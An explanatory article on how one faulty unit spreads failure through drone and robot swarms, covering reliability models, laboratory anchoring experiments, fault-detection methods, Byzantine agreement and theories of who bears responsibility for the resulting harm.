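# How One Faulty Unit Affects a Group of Autonomous Machines, and Who Answers for the Harm

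## How group failures and responsibility are described

Autonomous machines increasingly work in groups. Drones fly in formation, driverless cars share a road, and software agents built on language models split up a task and send each other the results. Each member of a group is a unit. A swarm is a group whose units coordinate largely by exchanging messages or observing each other, with no human steering each one. The links between units let a group keep working after it loses a member, but they can also spread one unit's fault to the rest. Reliability engineers have terms for how a failure spreads, while philosophers and lawyers have terms for who answers for the harm.

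In a hypothetical example, ten small drones search a field in a row, each keeping at least five metres from the next. Drone 4 has a loose antenna cable, and none of the others has a broken part. Drone 4's estimate of its own position jumps two metres to the east, and it broadcasts that estimate. Drone 5, which is to its east, moves further east to restore the gap. Drones 6 to 10 then move east in turn to keep their distance, until drone 10 leaves the field, hits a lamp post and falls onto a parked car.

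### Fault, error and failure

Engineers split what happened inside drone 4 into three steps: fault, error and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives widely used definitions of these terms for all of computing. A fault is the cause, here the loose cable. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, here the position estimate. A failure occurs when the error makes the unit behave wrongly towards others, here by broadcasting that estimate. One step does not always lead to the next. A fault can lie dormant for months if the loose cable still makes contact, and an error can disappear if a good satellite reading overwrites the estimate before the next broadcast.

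The chain then repeats in the next drone. Drone 4's failure is an external fault for drone 5, where it causes an error (a wrong value for the gap) and then a failure (a needless move). Avižienis and colleagues add a condition that bears on blame: an external fault can cause an error only if the receiving system already has a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. In drone 5, the vulnerability is software that accepts any position a neighbour sends. They also define trust as accepted dependence, and measure one system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures. By that measure, the designers of drone 5 trusted drone 4 completely, perhaps without ever thinking about it.

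Whether an event counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The false broadcast is a failure of drone 4, but for the swarm as a whole it is only an internal error that a better design would have tolerated. The swarm itself fails only when drone 10 leaves the field.

A unit can fail its group in three ways. It can stop. If drone 4 lands and goes silent, the others can detect its absence and close the gap. It can also fail partially, losing one function and keeping the rest. A drone with a weak motor, for example, may fly slowly but still broadcast and hold its place in the row. Or it can send false information, as drone 4 did. If receivers get different versions, so that drone 3 receives one position and drone 5 another, engineers call this a Byzantine failure. The term is also used more loosely for any false or inconsistent information that a unit sends, whether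 by malfunction or by intent. Stopping is usually the easiest of these failures for a group to survive, and the common claim that swarms are naturally robust is based mostly on that case.

Designers therefore try to make units fail in harmless ways. They build in a fail-safe, an action such as stopping or landing that a unit takes on its own when it detects a fault. A fail-safe depends on accurate detection, and a detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Drone 4, for example, never landed because nothing on board flagged the estimate.

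### Cascades and common causes

In a cascade, one unit's failure raises the chance that others fail, and their failures affect more units in turn. The drones in the row failed this way, each because of the one before. In a common-cause failure, one outside condition or shared component affects many units, which need not influence each other. For example, if the operator loads ten drones with a map that puts the edge of the field in the wrong place, all ten will cross the real edge, even with their radios off.

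Cascades and common-cause failures can be hard to tell apart from failure statistics alone. In their lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen classify both as dependent failures. Two failures are dependent when learning that one unit has failed changes the probability that the other has (Pr(E₁ | E₂) ≠ Pr(E₁)). A log in which drones tend to fail on the same days is therefore evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show which kind occurred. To distinguish them, an investigator needs the order of events and a path by which one failure could have led to the next. Rausand and Lundteigen also acknowledge that engineers have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of analysis, though the fullest definition they cite, from Smith and Watson in 1980, excludes cascades.

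The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, shows what a shared cause costs. Let p be the probability that any one unit fails during a mission. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that strike all the units at once, and the remaining 1 − β strikes each unit separately. For N units,

P(all N fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]^N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. The first has no exponent, because a single event takes out every unit.

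With ten units, p = 0.01 and no shared causes, all ten fail with probability 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is practically never. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), the slides of a reliability course at MIT, recalculates this with β = 0.01, so that one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, and the probability rises to 10^-4. With β = 0.1 it is about 10^-3, or one mission in a thousand, which is seventeen orders of magnitude higher than the independent estimate and only ten times lower than the probability for a single drone. At β = 0.1, the second drone provides nearly all the benefit of having spares. Two drones both fail with probability 0.00108, and ten drones all fail with probability 0.00100.

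A β of 0.1 is high but plausible. A checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors, though Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores look arbitrary. The factors they list as raising β include sharing the same design, software, maintenance staff and location. A swarm of identical drones over one field shares all four, so its β could well be higher than that of sensors in a plant.

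But the model is crude. It assumes that every shared cause disables all the units, when a real one might disable only three drones of ten. It also leaves out failures that spread from one unit to the next, which need a separate calculation. If each failing drone in a row of ten brings down the next with probability 0.9, a failure in the first reaches the tenth with probability 0.9^9, or about 0.39. One drone in the middle could check incoming positions, so that its neighbour's failure brings it down with probability only 0.1. The chance of the failure reaching the tenth drone would then fall to about 0.04, though the check would not prevent failures caused by the wrong map.

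The distinction between common-cause and cascading failures matters for preventing a repeat because the two call for different defences. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, a literature review, explains that barriers against common causes remove what couples the units together, while barriers against cascades interrupt the path along which a failure spreads. Dependence between units does not always lead to a cascade. *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, a 2025 review by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, finds three elements in engineers' definitions of a cascade: an initial event, propagation, and escalation of the outcome. If drone 6 had had a few metres to spare, drone 5 would still have made its needless move, but the failure would have spread no further.

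### Channels between units

In the drone example, the failure spreads through shared data, which requires no physical link. Failures can also spread through physical contact, the oldest channel. A drone that falls out of the air can hit another on the way down, and the damage may not disable the second drone immediately. Zhao and colleagues describe a form of dependence in which each failure does a random amount of damage to other components and the damage accumulates, so a drone might survive two hits and fail at the third.

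A fault in shared software is already in every unit, so it does not have to spread during the mission, and the same conditions trigger it in all of them. It also defeats the obvious defence of having the units compare answers. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors, which the detection mechanisms in use cannot tell apart. Ten drones that compare their answers will catch one faulty sensor, but if all ten run the same faulty code, they may agree on a wrong answer.

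A faulty unit can affect the group in two more ways when the group tries to recover. First, it can request help, and the unit that responds takes on extra work. This can go badly even if every message is accurate. Road networks show a similar effect. After a bridge on Interstate 85 in Atlanta collapsed in 2017, traffic moved to other roads and caused extensive congestion there. Second, a replacement request can bring in a fault that the group did not have before. The MIT slides' examples of common causes include a manufacturer that supplies defective replacement parts for every component of a class and a maintenance crew that repeats the same mistaken procedure on all of them.

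### Four kinds of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the damaged car can mean at least four things. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not blame is deserved. Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target for blame or praise. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, illustrates the difference with a laboratory scientist who drops a tube of toxins and kills her colleagues. If she stumbled because a fly flew into her eye, she caused the deaths, but we would not normally condemn her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also to blame. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear its other legal consequences. Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It often comes with a job, so it overlaps with what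 the chapter calls role responsibility, the duties of a position.

In the drone example, causation, moral blame, liability and the duty to explain can fall on different parties. Suppose a technician at a repair firm saw the loose cable and signed off on drone 4 anyway. The causes of the damage include the cable, the technician, the developers whose code accepted any position it received, and drone 10, which hit the car. Moral blame falls mainly on the technician, who knew about the cable. The company that operates the drones may have to pay for the car, if the law makes operators pay whether or not they did anything wrong. That company's safety manager, who was not at the field, may have to explain the accident to the aviation regulator. If the cable had instead shaken loose in flight after a proper inspection, the technician would not be to blame, but the company could still have to pay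 and its safety manager could still have to explain the accident.

Real accidents can seldom be traced to a single technician. Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He thought the two common responses, assigning responsibility by rank and assigning it to the whole body, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge people individually, by what they caused and by whether they acted knowingly and freely.

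Thompson (2017) returned to those tests almost four decades later in *Designing Responsibility*, which shows where the ordinary test of causation fails. Under that test, a person is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without their act. If drones 4 and 7 had both sent false positions, and either one would have pushed drone 10 off the field, the technician behind each could say that the accident would have happened anyway. If one technician can use that excuse, so can the other, and then nobody is responsible. Thompson's remedy, taken from the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, is to count an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. He is also strict about ignorance, which excuses only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager who did not foresee this particular cable is therefore not excused if she should have known that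 rushed inspections probably miss such things.

The Cambridge chapter and Thompson differ on how deep the problem goes. The chapter uses the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the ship was already unstable. The chapter treats this as a problem of knowledge, because several people were responsible but it is hard to find out who, for what, and how far. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, someone seems to deserve blame but no person meets the conditions for it. Thompson thinks that even when the facts are known and an inquiry has given each person their full share of blame, the harm may exceed the sum of the shares. Thompson's view seems to fit swarms better, because leaving a cable loose or a check out of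 the code is a small lapse even if ten drones come down on a crowd as a result.

Thompson points out that a court can fine a company or make it pay compensation without anyone first settling whether a company can be a moral agent. He also proposes appointing named overseers to monitor how an organisation is built and get its defects changed, so that after the next failure everyone knows who should have acted. The overseers have to be independent and well informed, and he admits that these requirements are in tension, since knowing an organisation well may mean depending on it.

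That remedy works best when only one organisation is involved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study of software agents for the Australian government, that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. If drones 1 to 5 belong to one company and drones 6 to 10 to another, the failure crosses from one company to the other between drone 5 and drone 6, and neither company's safety manager has authority over both drones.

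## Laboratory robots held back by one broken motor

A faulty unit can hold back its whole group even if it sends no false messages. Two studies found this in small wheeled robots that move as a group towards a light. In *Safety in Numbers* (2005), Alan Winfield and Julien Nembrini worked out how each kind of breakdown in one robot would affect the rest. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2010), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Winfield then disabled robots on purpose in a group of ten and timed the delay. In both papers, the most harmful robot was one whose motors had failed while everything else on board still worked.

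### How the group moves without a leader

The ten robots in the later trials were e-pucks, two-wheeled laboratory robots with a ring of eight infrared sensors. The light was an infrared beacon at one end of the arena. Each robot also carried infrared emitters that flashed 80 times a second, so that the others could tell a robot from background infrared. Every robot ran the same rule:

1. If anything comes within the avoidance distance, turn away from it.
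2. Time how long it has been since the last such turn. After 2.5 seconds without one, the robot has probably drifted away from the others, so it turns towards the centre of the flashing it detects.
3. Check whether the beacon is visible. If it is, use a slightly larger avoidance distance.

Steps 1 and 2 keep the robots in a loose cluster, and step 3 makes the cluster drift. The beacon sensor only registers on or off, so it does not indicate the beacon's direction. But robots near the beacon block the view of those behind them, leaving only the leading edge lit. A lit robot has most of its neighbours behind it, and its larger avoidance distance makes it turn away from them sooner, towards the beacon. The robots in shadow then turn back to a centre that has moved slightly forward. Ten robots drifted at about 12 centimetres a minute. A lone robot cannot find the beacon, and in the experiments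 the cluster needed at least five robots to drift.

The robots of 2005 used radio instead. Each robot broadcast its own identity and those of its neighbours. If it lost contact with a neighbour and too few of the others could still reach that neighbour, it turned round. The robots' task was to gather around the beacon, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill.

### Six faults and their effects

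In failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method, the analyst lists every way a part can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole system. Winfield and Nembrini treated a robot as the part and the swarm as the system. They listed six faults and considered the effect of each on five group behaviours, assuming that under 5% of the robots had the fault. Two of the behaviours, staying together and maintaining the radio network, do not require the group to travel. The other three are moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon.

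| Fault in one robot | Effect while the group stays put | Effect while the group has to travel |
|---|---|---|
| Motors | None | Holds the group back |
| Radio | The robot wanders off | The robot wanders off |
| Avoidance sensors | None | The robot may hit obstacles or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | None | None, or a slight slowdown |
| Control software | The robot wanders off | At worst, holds the group back |
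| Everything, as in a power failure | None | None |

Of the thirty combinations of fault and behaviour, fifteen had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stayed in place while the group needed to move. Total failure of a robot harmed the swarm least, even though it is the worst fault for the robot itself.

A robot with broken motors holds the group back because it keeps signalling, and the control rule counts anything that signals as a member. In the infrared version, nearby healthy robots that have not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds turn back towards the centre of a group that still includes the broken one. This effect is known as anchoring. By contrast, a dead robot sends no signal, so the others steer round it as an obstacle. A robot that has lost its radio wanders off, and the others treat it as a moving obstacle. The signal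 from a robot with broken motors is accurate, because the robot is there. The vulnerability is in the healthy robots' control rule, which never compares a neighbour's signal with its movement.

This analysis was qualitative, and Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that robot swarms deserve to be called robust. But they added that any future swarm used where safety matters would need built-in protection against partial failures, such as a behaviour that isolates the affected robot. Given that warning, a developer who builds a travelling swarm on a rule like this one, with no check for stuck members, would find it hard to pass Thompson's test for excusable ignorance.

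### The trials with ten robots

Bjerknes and Winfield measured the delay as "swarm self-repair" time, although no robot is repaired. It runs from when a robot's motors stop until the last robot still travelling with the group escapes the failed robot's influence. They compared robots that had failed completely with robots that had lost only their motors, and ran each case ten times.

| Condition | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
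|---|---|---|
| Baseline: passing a failed robot with no slowdown | 328 s | 174 s |
| One dead robot | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two dead robots | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors only | 1,279 s | not given |

One dead robot delayed the group by about a minute, which is less than the uncertainty in the two averages. One robot with failed motors delayed it by more than nine minutes. Ten runs is a small sample and the times vary a lot, but the gap between 387 and 879 seconds is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

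When one motor failed, the group always pulled free, though it sometimes left a healthy robot behind, circling the broken one. When two failed, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, as many as three healthy robots stayed with the broken pair. The average time of 1,279 seconds covers only those six runs, so it understates the damage. When Bjerknes and Winfield disabled sensors instead, the swarm slowed down, but every robot reached the beacon.

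### Why more robots can be less reliable

The usual argument for swarms is redundancy: if one robot fails, plenty remain. Bjerknes and Winfield began with a formula that captures this argument, the k-out-of-N model. It gives the probability that at least k of N robots still work after a time t:

P(k, N, t) = Σ C(N, i) · (e^(−λt))^i · (1 − e^(−λt))^(N−i), summed from i = k to i = N

Here i is the number of working robots, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. The failure rate λ is 1/MTBF, where MTBF is the mean time before a single robot fails, so e^(−λt) is the chance that a given robot still works at time t. The formula assumes that robots fail independently.

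Their swarm has ten robots (N = 10), and at least five must work (k = 5) because the drift needs five robots. They had no systematic failure data for e-pucks, so they took a mean time between failures of 480 minutes from a two-year record of 13 robots from three manufacturers. After 100 minutes, each robot still works with probability e^(−100/480), or 0.81, and the chance that at least five of the ten still work is 0.995. That chance falls to 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.71 after 300. With k fixed at five, adding robots can only raise it.

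But the formula treats a failed robot as absent, so it doesn't account for the anchoring caused by a robot with broken motors. To allow for this, Bjerknes and Winfield replaced two of the inputs. Since the swarm always recovered from one motor failure in ten but not from two, they assumed that it can tolerate a tenth of its robots failing, so k = 0.9N. They also replaced the arbitrary mission time with the self-repair time, which grows with the swarm. Larger swarms drift more slowly (speed falls as 1/√N) and are wider (diameter grows as √N). The swarm has to travel half its diameter, on average, to leave a failed robot behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N, and the measured 879 seconds for ten robots puts it at 87.9 seconds per robot.

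The table below shows this for three sizes. The expected number of failures is roughly N times the self-repair time divided by the mean time between failures (MTBF).

| Robots | Time to pull free | Failures expected in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.9 | 4 | 0.51 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate, but it quadruples the number that occur while the swarm is trying to pull free, because there are twice as many robots and the escape takes twice as long. The two numbers are equal at about 33 robots, and beyond that size, new robots tend to break down faster than the swarm can leave behind the ones that have already failed. Extra units then make things worse, whereas in the beta-factor model, shared causes of failure only limit how much extra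 units can help.

I would not trust the figure of 33, or the 40 robots at which Bjerknes and Winfield put reliability at a half.

The model treats every breakdown as the worst kind, but the MTBF of eight hours covers all kinds. When Bjerknes and Winfield also ran it with an MTBF of 24 hours, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grew from 20 robots to 70. The curve would be roughly the same if robots failed every eight hours but only one failure in three left a robot stuck and signalling, with the rest harmless. The tolerance of one tenth is also strict, since the swarm got through with two failed robots out of ten in six runs out of ten. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that all the measurements come from groups of ten. Despite these doubts, reliability under this control rule still falls beyond some swarm size.

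Winfield and Nembrini had reached a similar result in 2005 with a cruder formula for swarm reliability, R = (1 − p₁)^N − p₆^N, where N is the number of robots, p₁ is the chance that a robot loses only its motors and p₆ is the chance that it fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the most reliable swarm has three or four robots, and a swarm of 100 is about as reliable as a single robot (0.90). They rightly cautioned readers about this result, because the formula assumes that one motor failure defeats the entire swarm, which never happened in the later trials when one robot in ten lost its motors.

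### Other tasks and other control rules

Bjerknes and Winfield claim only to have refuted the general assumption that swarms are robust and scalable by default, and one counterexample is enough to do that. They expect the k-out-of-N approach to hold for any swarm whose results depend on robots interacting, as opposed to parallel work, which any one robot could finish alone and more robots only speed up. Their self-repair figures apply to one algorithm, though they expect the same decline wherever failures can outpace recovery.

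Other researchers have since found anchoring under a different rule. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated swarms of 25, 40 and 60 robots modelled on young locusts. The robots had no beacon, and each tried to keep a set distance from the neighbours it could see. A healthy swarm ended up moving in one direction. With 10% or 20% of the robots stuck in place, the healthy ones clustered around them and took longer to settle on a common direction, if they did so at all. Larger swarms appeared to degrade more easily at the same percentage of failures, which fits the 2010 model. Adding a rule that made robots match their neighbours' headings did not remove the problem.

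These robots recognise each other by sight, so a stuck robot can hold the others back without sending any signal. A robot with a flat battery would look the same as one with broken motors. This suggests that dead robots are harmless only if the others stop counting them as members. Shefi and colleagues reduced the problem by having each robot pause occasionally to see which neighbours were not moving, but this slowed the swarm when few robots had failed.

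A dead robot also holds up the others where there is no room to go around it. In *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments*, Aina, Bagheri and Goldman (2025) had three robots dig pellets from the end of a narrow tunnel while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. The working robots dug nearly twice as many pellets in 30 minutes when they deliberately pushed it aside on their way out as when they only tried to get past it or gave up. There were only three trials of each method.

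The clearest counter-example is a simulation in O'Keeffe's *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), in which robots fetch items and bring them back to a base. In open space, with ten robots that could each navigate alone, the healthy robots collected a median of 10 items each when nothing failed. With motor faults in two, four or six of the ten, they collected 10, 9 and 11. The robots were working in parallel, and redundancy protected the swarm as its advocates promise. O'Keeffe then put the robots in corridors, where they depended on a chain of links back to the base. There, two motor faults among ten robots cut the healthy robots' median from 4 items to 0. With twenty robots in the same corridors, four faults left the median unchanged at 5, so using a larger swarm can sometimes solve the problem.

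Replacing failed robots did not reliably help. When O'Keeffe shut them down where they stood and sent in new ones, the disabled robots piled up. Working robots spend longer near an obstacle when they have to steer around it, so they are more likely to break down there and add to the pile. In the corridors, this could stop the collecting altogether.

Motor failures do little damage in some other settings too. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes simulated agents that arrange themselves in a lattice. Agents that froze after the lattice had formed did not affect its quality. That agrees with the 2005 analysis, in which a motor fault is harmless until the group has to travel. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) reports that motors on real floating robots often cut out without compromising the swarm's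 overall performance, though these stoppages were temporary and nobody induced them systematically.

Tests that only remove robots cannot show whether a swarm tolerates a faulty robot that stays in the group. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), simulated groups kept foraging, navigating and searching after some robots failed, but the paper presents these as representative tests, not as a worst-case guarantee. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes a sharper test, which compares 25 robots, one of them faulty, with 24 healthy ones. If the 24 do better, the faulty robot is worse than no robot. In the paper's worked example, the swarm passed this test with up to two robots that could not pick up items, but failed it with a single robot that could not deliver them.

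## Robots that report faults in themselves and in each other

A robot with broken motors holds its group back because the others still treat it as a member. If they could identify it as stuck, they could leave it behind, repair it or call for a replacement. The robot can report its own fault, the others can detect that it has gone silent, or they can track how it moves. All three methods miss some faults and raise some false alarms.

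### Self-reports, silence and observation

A hardware fault usually changes both what a robot senses and what its control program does next. Christensen, in *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, used this to let robots detect their own faults. He recorded real robots performing three tasks, in working order and after he injected a fault, and trained neural networks to tell the recordings apart. A single network could learn to recognise several faults in both motors and sensors. But a robot whose software has frozen cannot report anything. Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024) also note, in *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, that a robot whose speed sensors have failed along with its motors may register that it is moving and classify itself as healthy.

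Robots can detect a failed neighbour by noticing that it has stopped sending a regular "I am alive" signal, which engineers call a heartbeat. In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009) used flashing lights as the heartbeat, an idea taken from fireflies. Each robot flashes at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to its neighbours' flashes until the whole group flashes together. The others treat a robot that stops flashing as faulty. Christensen and colleagues report that the method detected failed robots correctly and promptly, on real robots and in simulation, and that a swarm with simulated repairs survived fairly high failure rates.

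The method works best for robots that have failed completely. A robot that has lost only its motors can still flash on time, so its neighbours would miss the fault that did the most harm in the trials with ten robots. Christensen's solution was to have a robot stop flashing when it detects a lesser fault in itself. Using one channel for both the self-report and the heartbeat is simple, but neighbours can't tell whether a dark robot has a flat battery, a weak wheel or just a broken lamp.

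Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, had robots check their neighbours for faults. The observing robot simulates its neighbour's control program to predict what the neighbour should do, then compares the prediction with what the neighbour actually does. A large difference suggests a fault. A robot with broken motors should fail this check as soon as it ought to move. A software fault could go undetected if both robots run the same faulty code, because the simulated neighbour would make the same mistake as the real one.

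A swarm can also detect faults by comparing each robot with the majority. Danesh Tarapore and colleagues reduced each robot's behaviour to six yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a neighbour within 15 centimetres, and treated behaviour that only a minority showed as a sign of a fault. This requires no model of correct behaviour, but it fails if most robots have the same fault. *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms* (O'Keeffe, 2024) describes how this problem can develop gradually. Dust on motors and sensors is one of the most common causes of failure in the field, and it builds up on every robot. As they all slow down, slow movement becomes normal and a worn robot no longer stands out.

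Carminati and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples, so its standard does not change with the swarm's behaviour. They simulated 20 e-pucks in a three-metre arena, with seven kinds of fault and four tasks. The robots classified each other for nine seconds, then exchanged verdicts for one second. Once a robot held five verdicts on the same neighbour, it accepted the majority verdict. With one faulty robot in the swarm, the better version of the detector beat Tarapore's method in 20 of the 28 combinations of fault and task. It was nearly perfect at detecting broken wheel motors while the robots were gathering. Its average performance was about the same with 90% of the robots faulty as with 20%.

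The observers could not detect some faults. When the range-and-bearing sensor failed while the robots were spreading out at random, their movements did not change, because that task does not use the sensor. The fault would show only once the swarm got a new task that used it. The observers also relied partly on the robot they were judging, since two of their five measurements were wheel speeds sent by that robot.

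Detecting that some robot has failed is also easier than identifying which one. Clemente and Feletti proved this in *Fault Detection and Identification by Autonomous Mobile Robots* for very simple robots that look identical, have no names and can store or signal only a few colours of light. They considered permanent crashes and allowed no false alarms. The swarm could reliably detect a crash in only three of the 12 combinations of memory, signalling and timing they examined. It could not identify the crashed robot even when the robots acted in step and had both memory and signals. Such a swarm can stop and call a human but cannot indicate which robot to replace. Giving every robot an identity number avoids this particular limit.

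### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 10 robots in a swarm of 1,000 are faulty, and a detector catches 90% of faulty robots but raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy ones. It will report 9 faulty robots and about 20 healthy ones. If an operator replaces every reported robot, about two-thirds of those replaced will be healthy. Healthy robots outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces most of the alarms.

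Requiring several reports helps a great deal if the observers make their mistakes independently:

| Rule for replacing a robot | Faulty robots replaced, of 10 | Healthy robots replaced, of 990 | Share of replacements that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 9.0 | 19.8 | 69% |
| Two reports out of two | 8.1 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Three reports out of five | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |

But neighbours watching the same robot often make the same mistake. Suppose that another 1% of the healthy robots, about ten, are working in a corner where their movements look wrong to every neighbour. All five neighbours of each robot report it as faulty, and about half of the replacements are again mistaken. Voting also misses any fault that none of the five neighbours can see. As in the beta-factor model, extra units help only against independent errors.

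Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm, a healthy robot has a 70% chance of at least one in 60 independent checks. A swarm that votes every ten seconds, as Carminati's did, makes 60 checks in ten minutes.

Published scores can hide how many alarms are false. Carminati and colleagues combine detection and false alarms in one number, the F-score, weighted so that missed faults count more:

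F = 5PR / (4P + R)

Here R is the share of faulty robots that the detector catches, and P is the share of its alarms that are correct. In the example, R is 0.9 and P is 0.31, so F is 0.65, a fairly high score for a detector whose alarms are mostly wrong. P also depends on how common faults are. If 20% of the robots were faulty, as in Carminati and colleagues' training data, the same detector would have a P of 0.92 and an F of 0.90. A score from a test with many faults is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in a swarm where faults are rare.

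### Repair, reassignment or replacement

An alarm alone does not show whether to repair a robot, give it another job or replace it. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, added a diagnosis. In their simulation, each robot records six features of its own behaviour, such as whether it is moving at more than a fifth of its top speed, and its neighbours estimate the same features from outside. A robot with broken motors still sends commands to its wheels, so it records movement when its neighbour sees none. If the two records disagree in about 88% of 29 successive observations, the neighbour declares a fault, approaches the robot and runs six tests in order:

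1. Tell it to stop. If it ignores the message and keeps moving, its software has frozen.
2. If it does not respond and is not moving, its power has failed.
3. Check whether it detects the tester beside it. If not, its sensors have failed.
4. Ask it to turn on each wheel. If it cannot, a motor has failed.
5. Ask it to drive straight. If it curves, a motor is weak.
6. Ask it to turn a full circle. If it loses sight of the tester on the way, its sensors are partly blind.

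The test result leads to one of three simulated repairs: a restart with fresh power, new sensors or new motors. If the fault still persists, the swarm shuts the robot down and leaves it as an obstacle. A robot that passes every test goes back to work, so the tests also catch false alarms.

After a successful repair, the tester stores the pattern of disagreement and shares it with the other robots. When a similar pattern appears later, the swarm can try the same repair without running the tests. In an hour of simulated time, swarms of 10 to 160 robots diagnosed 68% to 76% of faults from memory, and 3% to 5% of the attempts to do so failed. Swarms of ten robots took about 44 seconds on average to detect a fault. The median number of robots shut down was zero in swarms of up to 90 and one in swarms of 160. Ten robots that started with another swarm's memory diagnosed 93% of faults from memory.

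These figures describe diagnosis after an alarm. O'Keeffe and colleagues did not measure how sensor noise affects detection, but they expected it to increase false alarms drastically. Each false alarm keeps two robots busy with tests. Their simulation also assumed reliable messages and one fault per robot. It never let more than half of the swarm be faulty at once, so there were always enough robots to run the tests. They said they knew of no swarm robot that could replace its own parts.

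Researchers also tested the 2018 system on the light-seeking task of Bjerknes and Winfield, with one to five faulty robots out of ten, and diagnosis improved the swarm's progress in most cases. Robots whose fault left them able to sense only what was ahead sometimes sped up the whole group, because they did not turn back towards the robots behind them. Replacing them in those cases would have slowed the swarm down. A fault can also leave a robot fit for a different job. For example, a robot with dead motors and a working radio could serve as a fixed relay. The 2018 system did not reassign robots, but it did identify which function a robot had lost, which a swarm would need to know before giving it a new job.

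*Predictive Fault Tolerance for Autonomous Robot Swarms* (2023) proposed that robots detect wear early enough to drive themselves to a repair station. In his 2024 paper, O'Keeffe simulated this with up to 20 robots that all wore out at different rates. His detector compares short recordings of each robot's behaviour with those of other robots, and it can also use recordings it has learned to associate with faults. On average, the swarms kept 70% to 97% of their fault-free performance, and the detector prevented breakdowns in the field in most of the cases tested.

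O'Keeffe noted in 2025 that the best moment for a robot to raise an alarm depends in practice on whether it can still reach a safe place. If the alarm comes too late, the robot is stranded. If it comes too early, the group loses a robot that is still useful, and the extra calls for replacements can overload the robots that answer them.

### Agreement when some reports are false

All these methods assume that robots pass on what they have observed. Byzantine units, which computer scientists often call liars, break that assumption.

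Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out when the other units can still agree. They required that all correct units settle on the same value and that, if the sender is correct, this value be the one it sent. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f units that send false messages.

Three robots cannot reliably agree on a report if one of them may send false messages. Suppose robot A reports to B that it is working, but C tells B that A reported a fault. Either A sent two different reports or C changed the one it received, and B cannot tell which. With a fourth robot, D, B can compare the report it received from A with the versions that C and D pass on. If C is the faulty robot, the other two versions match what A sent. If A is faulty, B, C and D pass on what they received unchanged, so all three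 have the same set of versions and choose the same majority.

The result assumes that every message arrives unaltered, the receiver can identify the sender, missing messages can be detected, and every unit can reach every other. Small robots with short-range radios often cannot meet these conditions. Digital signatures relax the limit. If anyone can check that a report came from A, C cannot alter it undetected, and the correct units can agree no matter how many others send false reports.

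Without signatures, units must exchange many messages to agree on a single report. The original algorithm takes 9 messages to handle one liar among four units, 156 for two among seven, and 3,609 for three among ten. Later algorithms need far fewer, but the units can still agree on a false report. If A has a broken sensor and tells all the others that it is healthy, they will all agree that it is.

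### Averages that leave out the extremes

Robots can get close to a common value for a measurement such as temperature by repeatedly averaging their own values with their neighbours' values. Suppose a robot holds the value 11 and receives 10, 11, 12 and 100 from its neighbours. The mean of all five values is 28.8. If the robot drops the highest and lowest values it received, the mean of the remaining two and its own 11 is about 11.3.

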